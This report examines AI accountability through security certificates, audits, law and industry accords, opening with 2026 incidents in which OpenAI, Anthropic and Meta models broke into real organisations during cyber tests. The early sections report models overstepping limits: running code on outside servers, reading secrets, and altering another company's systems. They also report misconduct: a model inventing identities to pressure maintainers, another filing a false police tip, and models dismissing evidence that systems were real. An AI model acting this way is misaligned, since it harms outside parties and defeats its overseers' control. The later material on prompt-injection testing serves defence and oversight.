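| Those affected learned of the company's role | 21 July, ten days after models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers | From 27 July, in some cases about three months after the event | Unclear |
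| Public learned of the company's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 30 July, from Anthropic | Early August, from a news report |

The largest case involved OpenAI. Its models ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found the intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the alarm to the break-in the next day.

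In late May, eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, one of its teams saw models using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious those earlier signs were. The company concedes that it should have responded earlier to some signs.

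OpenAI (2026) placed its review under a safety committee of its board and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, separately investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI also paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. The praise carries some weight because Hugging Face was the injured party, although OpenAI had also given it access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. Some facts came from other sources. According to Fortune (2026), Modal Labs confirmed to reporters a week after OpenAI's first announcement that the models had entered its systems too.

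OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and contacted the three affected organisations four days later. The two it initially managed to reach had noticed nothing. Without Anthropic's review and disclosure, they might never have known about the incidents.

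Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, reasoning that the models had been instructed to attack and believed everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that reading on 9 September, after a deeper review and the discovery of the fourth incident. It concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real (Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*). Anthropic also admitted, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us." Both the first account and the correction came from the company with the most at stake, and its willingness to look again counts in its favour.

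Meta disclosed much less. Mann, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in the news site The Information that one of Meta's models had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta then confirmed that it was investigating an incident and attributed it to an error by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, according to Reuters (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Huo's NPR report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), described Meta's statement as brief and vague.

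Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic attributed those incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Meta, in its statement, attributed the error to its contractor. The difference matters for accountability because the developer, not the injured company, chooses the contractor.

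Official evaluators can cause such incidents too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Brinsa describes how the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainers. They refused after an outside developer warned them.

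When researchers replayed that test, newer Anthropic models started the attack in at most 13% of attempts, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that recognising the test explains the improvement. The institute considers this unclear because the newer models mention being tested far more often. The developer and the evaluator had the same records but could not agree on how much the problem had shrunk.

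### Whether the certificates covered the tests

These incidents give no reason to think an auditor lied. More likely, the certificates did not cover the systems involved, though the public record is not enough to tell. OpenAI's compliance table lists products for business customers, not research systems for testing unreleased models. But a certificate can also cover systems that support a product, so the table alone does not prove that the tests fell outside the certificate's scope.

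Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. An audit concerned mainly with protecting customer data could reasonably have excluded those tests, and would probably have covered Irregular's systems only as a supplier's. It is unclear which certificates, if any, covered Meta's AI testing. A certification can leave out some of an organization's systems. METR's SOC 2 report, for example, excludes its developers' sandboxes.

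If the tests were outside their scope, the certificates could be completely accurate. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, which is roughly what a customer reads a SOC 2 report to find out. Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, was not relying on OpenAI's certificate.

If the audits covered the tests, the auditors would need to explain what they missed. They could not have been expected to find software flaws that nobody yet knew about. But ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 auditors do examine how a company passes on reports of security problems, and at OpenAI an important warning took weeks to reach the people who needed it.

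The companies' explanations support the idea that safeguards were weaker in tests than in products. OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. An auditor could check both the monitoring and the security of test environments if a certificate covered them.

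The auditor's method would matter as much as the audit's scope. If an auditor had picked 40 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random and read them closely, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been about 0.2%. With 1,000 runs, it would have been about 4%. An auditor who instead asked for proof that the test machines had no internet connection could have found the problem in an afternoon. Sampling works well for common failures, such as former employees who still have accounts, but for a rare and serious failure, the auditor should directly test the control meant to prevent it.

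Security audits would probably miss some incidents however wide their scope. Brinsa describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It came across a police appeal about an unsolved killing and submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The form was public, so the model did not break into anything. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts but did not mention submitting forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

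Records helped the companies investigate the incidents, whether or not anyone had certified them. Anthropic could search its tests back to April only because it had kept the transcripts, and OpenAI reconstructed its models' actions day by day. This supports the earlier argument that accountability depends on trustworthy records. The certificates played no visible part, as neither company cites its ISO certificates or SOC 2 report in its main public accounts of what happened.

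### Which incidents become public

The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of which company is safest, because ranking developers this way would penalize those that search hardest. The three companies' cases are also not independent, because one disclosure prompted the next search and two of the companies used the same contractor.

After the first two, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they "do not establish an industry pattern" (Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*). Meta's disclosure a week later and the fourth Anthropic incident make it more likely that the problem is wider. They still do not show how often it happens, because nobody has published comparable searches for the rest of the industry.

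These cases also cannot show whether certification prevents harm, because an attack that fails because an auditor made a company cancel an old key goes unreported. The Delve files cover only one vendor's clients and became known through a leak, so the share of suspicious reports among them cannot be applied to SOC 2 reports in general. However, the testing incidents show that a company can hold accurate security certificates and still have an AI system that attacks strangers, at least in the case of the two companies known to hold them.

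### Answering to officials

Public officials could demand answers that customers and auditors had not asked for. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. They also asked it to protect employees who report problems, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

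Alabama went further on 21 August by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to produce information. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI's own account, however, describes safeguards that existed but failed or did not cover the tests. One of the subpoena's sixteen requests is for the names of everyone who raised a safety concern. The names could help investigators find out who knew what in May, but requesting them could also discourage employees from speaking up next time.

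Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) avoids the problem of many hands by addressing its subpoena to six OpenAI entities together with their employees, officers, board members and affiliates. An investigator can follow an incident from a product into a research system and on to a contractor, whereas an auditor normally examines only what falls within the certificate's scope.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice served its own investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The department had approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, so it already had a relationship with OpenAI that did not depend on security certification.

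Meta received a letter from the US Senate, which Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published on its website. The letter rejects "misconfigurations" as an excuse when the stakes are so high, and calls for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Senators can embarrass a company and write laws, but a letter does not oblige Meta to reply. In September, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside audits of their controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

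Certificates could still matter in Alabama. The state issued its subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law, which covers what a company leads people to believe. If OpenAI had used a certificate for its products to suggest that its research was equally secure, an investigator could compare that suggestion with the certificate's scope. A company that got a SOC 2 report through Delve could face the same comparison, with the auditor's working papers as evidence.

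## Laws, court rulings and government agreements

Alabama's investigators could use a certificate as evidence of what a company led people to believe. Some laws go further and give a standard, or a certificate based on it, a fixed legal effect. This usually favours the company, because anyone who complains then has more to prove.

Suppose Calder AI starts selling software that ranks job applicants. The software ranks a well-qualified 58-year-old accountant near the bottom, the employer rejects her, and she suspects it marks down older people. Without a special rule, a court could treat Calder's certificates as some evidence of care, but they would not decide the case. A US appeals court explained why in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still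 held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

Hiring software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and Article 17 requires companies that provide such systems to have a quality management system. The article states this duty in general terms and leaves the detail to a standard, which gains legal force in steps:

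1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that matches a duty in the Act.
2. A committee drafts the standard, and the two bodies adopt and publish it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first one for the Act in July 2026.
3. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 became applicable in this way on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
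4. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching duty.
5. An authority can still question the company and rebut the presumption, but it has to show what is wrong.

The law firm CMS stresses in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that this is not automatic approval. EN 18286 also covers only Article 17, so Calder could use the standard to show that it has procedures for testing its software and reporting serious incidents, but not that the software treats older applicants fairly. CEN and CENELEC are developing other standards for the Act's remaining duties.

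An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give Calder this presumption. CEPA describes ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as overlapping but not interchangeable, because the first concerns the general management of AI and the second targets specific legal duties. In a comparison for a webinar, BSI (2026) found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, provides the legal compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still reuse its existing system. BSI's sales page for the new standard, *BS EN 18286:2026*, offers a mapping for this purpose and advertises "lower liability exposure".

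Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The presumption does not extend to accuracy, human oversight or the quality of the training data.

Calder may not need an outside auditor, because under Article 43, providers of hiring software assess their own systems before selling them. Providers of some biometric systems can also choose self-assessment if they have followed the cited standards in full. Otherwise they need an outside body to assess the system, so following a standard can reduce outside scrutiny.

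Most of these duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed the duties for hiring software and other standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and began on 2 August 2026. For now, Calder can follow a standard for showing compliance with a duty that does not yet apply to it. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but the postponed duties do not protect applicants rejected in the meantime.

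Because the standard has legal force, it also matters who wrote it and how. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The applicant's own claim in Europe

The presumption applies between Calder and the authorities. The accountant can complain to an authority, but the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. For that she would use the EU's older rules on discrimination at work. Those rules can shift the burden of proof in the opposite direction, because if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

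The accountant may struggle to find such facts because she cannot see how the software ranked anyone else. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a rejected software developer, the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired. It added that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. Calder's audit records could help the employer explain its decision, or help the accountant if they show that nobody tested the software for age bias.

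People physically injured by an AI system will have a stronger position. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product breached mandatory safety rules. The directive does not cover the loss of a job, so it would not help the accountant.

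### Ohio's safe harbour

American states have experimented more with safe harbours, which protect a company that followed a named standard from some or all liability. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, became the model. It gives companies a defence against claims that they failed to prevent a data breach through reasonable security.

To use the defence, the company must show that it had a written security programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list. The list includes the ISO/IEC 27000 family, NIST's cybersecurity framework and FedRAMP. Card companies can use PCI DSS together with another framework. The appropriate scale of the programme depends on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

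The law requires conformity rather than a certificate, so Calder could offer its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate only as evidence that it conformed. The victims could reply that the certificate did not cover the system that leaked their data, or that Calder had stopped following its programme after the audit. Calder has to prove the defence, so gaps in its evidence count against it.

Ohio's legislators wrote that they were creating an incentive and not a minimum standard, so a company may ignore the list and defend itself in the ordinary way. The defence covers only data breaches. Calder might be able to use it if an attacker manipulated its email agent into leaking private data, but not against claims from pensioners defrauded by one of its customers. A safe harbour modelled on Ohio's therefore matches the scope of a security certificate fairly well, as long as legislators do not extend it to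 harms that the certificate does not cover.

Texas adopted a weaker version for data breaches in 2025. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees that follow a suitable security programme can avoid exemplary damages, which a court adds as punishment, but victims can still recover their actual losses.

### AI laws in Texas and Colorado

Texas also has an AI law, in force since 1 January 2026. It prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI intending to, for example, discriminate unlawfully or encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

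A company has a defence if it discovers the violation itself, through feedback, adversarial testing or following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as such a framework. But a certificate alone would not be enough, because the company must also have found the violation, a condition that rewards companies for looking.

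The accountant would gain little from the Texas law. She cannot sue under it, and evidence that the software harms older applicants more than others does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. She would have to rely on ordinary employment law, which the defence does not affect.

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closer to making compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 a legal defence. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework, and the act named ISO/IEC 42001 as one. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 before its main duties took effect. The narrower replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated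 decisions. It drops the duty of care and the defence attached to it.

| Law | What the company must do | What it gains | Effect on an injured person's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Follow a cited standard | Authorities presume that it meets the matching duty | None directly |
| Ohio, data breaches | Maintain a security programme that conforms to a listed framework | A defence to negligence and similar claims | Can defeat it |
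| Texas, data breaches | Maintain a suitable programme and have fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary damages | Reduces it |
| Texas, AI | Discover the violation itself | A defence against the attorney general | None, but the law gives no right to sue |
| Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | Find and correct the violation, and follow a recognised framework | A defence against the attorney general | None, but the act gave no right to sue |

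### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not offer employers legal protection in return for the audit.

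The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and continue to use the tool. The law also doesn't require a ratio for age, so an audit could be complete and honest without covering the age bias the accountant suspects.

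*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

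Employers also have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. One reason was that it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor.

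Enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The studies do not measure whether the audits reduced discrimination, but with so few public audits, any effect on applicants was probably small.

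Job applicants can sue over discrimination by hiring software without an audit of it. Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its software. In 2024 the judge allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings did not establish that Workday had discriminated, but they show how a court can make a software supplier answer a claim under an old employment law, with no certificate or AI standard involved.

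### Suing the certifier

If a certified company cannot pay, its victims may seek compensation from its certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone, until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, as EU law required before PIP could sell the implants. PIP went bankrupt, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

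One German patient claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had visited PIP eight times over ten years, always with advance notice. It had never examined PIP's business records, and she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier of medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim later that year.

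Other patients had more success in court. In 2020 the same German court decided in another case that the rules for certifiers also exist to protect patients, so a careless certifier can owe them compensation. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Court of Appeal in Paris found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. Women who had received the same implants therefore waited about a decade to learn whether the certifier owed them compensation, and the answer depended on the country.

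TÜV Rheinland was doing a job that EU law had created to protect patients. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier usually has only a voluntary contract with its client, so a third party would find it harder to argue that the certifier owed them a duty of care. SOC 2 auditors benefit from a similar limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender could sue accountants it had no contract with for fraud, but not for negligence. Other states have since adopted broader liability rules. An auditor that restricts who may rely on its report, as Insight Assurance did with METR's report, probably also reduces the number of people who could sue it successfully.

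### The federal draft on independent verifiers

An American proposal would give AI auditors a public task and much stronger legal protection than TÜV Rheinland had. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June. It would cover frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliated companies. A federal centre would license "independent verification organisations", and each developer would have to hire one within a year and undergo an audit every six months.

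The audits would go well beyond security. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. The framework would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The draft therefore covers severe forms of both misuse and misalignment, but not harms such as a deepfake, fraud against an individual or biased ranking of job applicants.

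Several provisions address weaknesses in ordinary certification:

- The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the report must describe any significant limits on that access.
- The verifier sends its report to the federal centre, not only to the client. State attorneys general can opt in to receive it.
- If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days, and the developer has another seven days to respond.
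- The centre can order extra audits, including to reproduce a previous result, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.
- A developer that breaks the main audit rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

The developer would still choose its verifier, but from a list of licensed firms. The centre would set rules on conflicts of interest and would have to revoke a firm's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict that SOC 2 auditors lack. But no existing test can show that a model has no hidden aims, so a careful verifier could lose its licence over a failure that no known method would have revealed.

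The draft would make a licensed verifier immune from almost every claim over a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the claimant must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Negligence of the kind found in the Paris case would not be enough. If a model's cyberattack cost a company $1 billion but injured nobody, the company could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had deliberately lied. The draft forbids verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply only to developers, so a dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

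There is a reasonable case for giving verifiers some immunity. A verifier with modest revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms might accept the work without protection. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would address this and still leave victims of a careless audit some redress. Immunity for deliberate lies is much harder to justify.

Developers would receive no such immunity. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but preserve general state laws, rules on how companies use AI, and people's existing right to sue for negligence. It would exempt the audit reports from public requests for government records, although developers and verifiers would have to keep copies for at least five years. The audit rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would be due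 after a year, leaving time for only about four or five rounds.

### The White House accord

While the draft remained a proposal, the companies made a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

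1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and oversees the repairs.

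The accord covers conduct like that summer's break-ins during tests, but it creates no legal duty or penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch, with only vague mention of possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories have now agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee carry out a first compliance review by the same date. The audits themselves have no deadline. The auditors could therefore start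 work a month before the companies have settled the standards to audit against, and a company could go years without a finished audit and still keep its promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define the auditor's qualifications, independence or handling of conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. An auditor might, for example, examine controls it had helped to design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality reviews.

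Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and such rules would favour firms like it over new competitors. An employee of another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both have something to gain, but anyone can check the criticism against the accord's text. New York's law shows what can happen when the definition of an auditor is vague, and the allegations against Delve's auditors show why buyers worry about price competition.

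Someone harmed by a signatory's model could not sue for breach of the accord, but the accord might still help them indirectly. If a company publicly claimed to have an independent auditor but had hired a firm it controlled, a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive. A board committee that received a warning and ignored it would also leave a record of what the directors knew.

### Whom a shield protects

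Supporters of safe harbours want to reward companies that submit to outside checks. Fathom, an American nonprofit, proposes that governments license verifiers, and that a company that passes verification should get a rebuttable presumption that it met a heightened standard of care. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom expects clearer liability, access to insurance and a market advantage to attract companies. The certainty is useful because a small firm can prepare for a published standard more easily than for a court's later view of what was reasonable. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards* adds that better information about AI systems can help both people who sue and companies that can show a defensible process.

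Whether a legal shield encourages a company to take care depends on what the company must do to get it. Suppose that a Calder product causes $10 million of harm a year, and that safeguards costing $3 million a year would prevent 60% of it. If Calder had to compensate everyone, the safeguards would save it $6 million in compensation, so it would adopt them. Now suppose that a $500,000 certificate protects Calder from every claim without requiring the safeguards. Calder would save money by buying only the certificate, and the victims would bear the full $10 million.

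A better certificate would require the safeguards. Calder would then spend $3.5 million on them and prevent $6 million of harm, but the remaining victims would bear $4 million that Calder would otherwise have paid. Ohio's defence involves this trade-off even when it works as intended. The Texas rule for small businesses is better for victims because it removes only punitive damages, not compensation.

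The reward also depends on how much liability the company would otherwise face. If only one in ten of Calder's victims could win compensation, Calder would expect to pay $1 million a year, and spending $3.5 million to qualify for protection would not be worthwhile. Safe harbours are therefore a weak incentive to prevent harms that people can rarely sue over, which include much of the misuse and misalignment that security certificates do not cover.

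The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and miss the main causes of risk and the harms that affect people most. Its example is New York's law, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. That law gave employers no immunity, so it shows that a legally required audit can achieve little, but not that protecting companies from liability has harmed anyone. The warning about such protection rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, which is sound wherever a company can qualify through paperwork alone.

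A rebuttable presumption is safer than complete immunity, but only for people who can obtain the evidence to rebut it. If Calder's certificate created a presumption that its hiring software was fair, the accountant would have to rebut it without seeing the software, the test results or the other applicants' rankings. A legislature that wanted to reward certification could require a company to hand over its full audit report and test records before relying on the presumption in court.

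## Assessments that go beyond security

A presumption that Calder's hiring software is fair would be easier to defend if someone had tested it for fairness. Several organisations now offer or propose assessments that cover how an AI system behaves as well as how securely its owner protects it. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is the furthest along, and companies already hold certificates under it.

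### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme presents itself as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of which are optional.

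In the assessment, an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the company's policies and operational controls once a year, and AIUC itself tests the agent at the start and then at least every three months. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes tests using thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

Testers could send Calder's email agent messages with hidden instructions and see whether it obeys them. They could also tell it only to draft replies, then check whether it sends any. A SOC 2 auditor might confirm that the agent has only the permissions it needs, but these tests would show how it uses them.

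Testing every three months is a clear improvement on an annual audit. But if Calder updates its agent every two weeks, it will release about six versions between tests. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest retest.

According to KPMG, certificate holders include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Lovable, one of the companies that left Delve. KPMG also has a certificate for a voice agent that interviews KPMG staff and collects their expertise. A KPMG spokesperson told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risks.

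In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combined assurance under SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The pairing makes sense because a buyer of Calder's agent wants to know about both the company's controls and the agent's behaviour.

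However, "comprehensive" is too strong, because business risk is mostly risk to the companies that sell and use the agent. The losses of the pensioners whom Calder's customer defrauded count as business risk only if they end up costing one of those companies money.

The name could also confuse buyers. Targeted News Service's *EisnerAmper Partners Help Develop New SOC 2 + AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that the accounting firm EisnerAmper, whose partners helped develop the offering, calls it a "SOC 2 + AIUC-1 Certification". But a SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's opinion rather than a certification, so a buyer should find out which statements come from an accountant and which from AIUC.

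### What AIUC-1 tests and what it leaves out

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, summarises most of the areas that concern behaviour. The table combines its summary with Zeltser's account and the list of controls in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

| Risk | What AIUC-1 provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker manipulates the agent with hidden instructions | Adversarial tests | Attacks unlike those in the scenarios |
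| The agent takes actions nobody authorised | Tests for unauthorised use of tools | Rare failures, and situations nobody thought to test |
| The agent invents facts | Tests for false answers | Errors in specialised work |
| The agent produces harmful content | Outside testing, monitoring, human review of flagged outputs | Harm that depends on what the user does with the output |
| A customer uses the agent for a cyberattack or a catastrophe | Safeguards that the company implements or documents | Whether the safeguards work |
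| A customer defrauds individuals | No control aimed specifically at fraud in these summaries | Most of the problem |
| The model conceals its aims during tests | Nothing that would reveal them | The whole problem |

The tests deal directly with two of Calder's four harms, the data leak and the unauthorised refunds, which ISO/IEC 42001 left to the company's own processes.

Coverage is weakest for the harms that could be most severe. CompliancePoint lists a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks, and a similar one for catastrophic misuse. Under that wording, a company might comply by describing its safeguards. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can be enough for some controls in the society and safety areas. The Cloud Security Alliance lists outside testing under safety, so that area probably includes some controls that require testing and others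 that documentation can satisfy.

An agent faces thousands of tests for errors such as inventing a refund policy, but may need only paperwork to address the risk that it could help a customer break into a company. This gap matters more now that agents can take over hardened networks, so AIUC has good reason to make testing compulsory for that risk too.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser points out that the seller also decides which agent, tools and data flows to include in the assessment. Calder could get a certificate for its email agent, connect the agent to a payment system the next day, and keep showing customers the same certificate until somebody asked what it covered.

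AIUC-1 includes controls that would help an investigator. CompliancePoint lists logs of the agent's actions and outputs, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The logs could settle the dispute over Calder's refunds, provided Calder had not altered them.

### Who profits from AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

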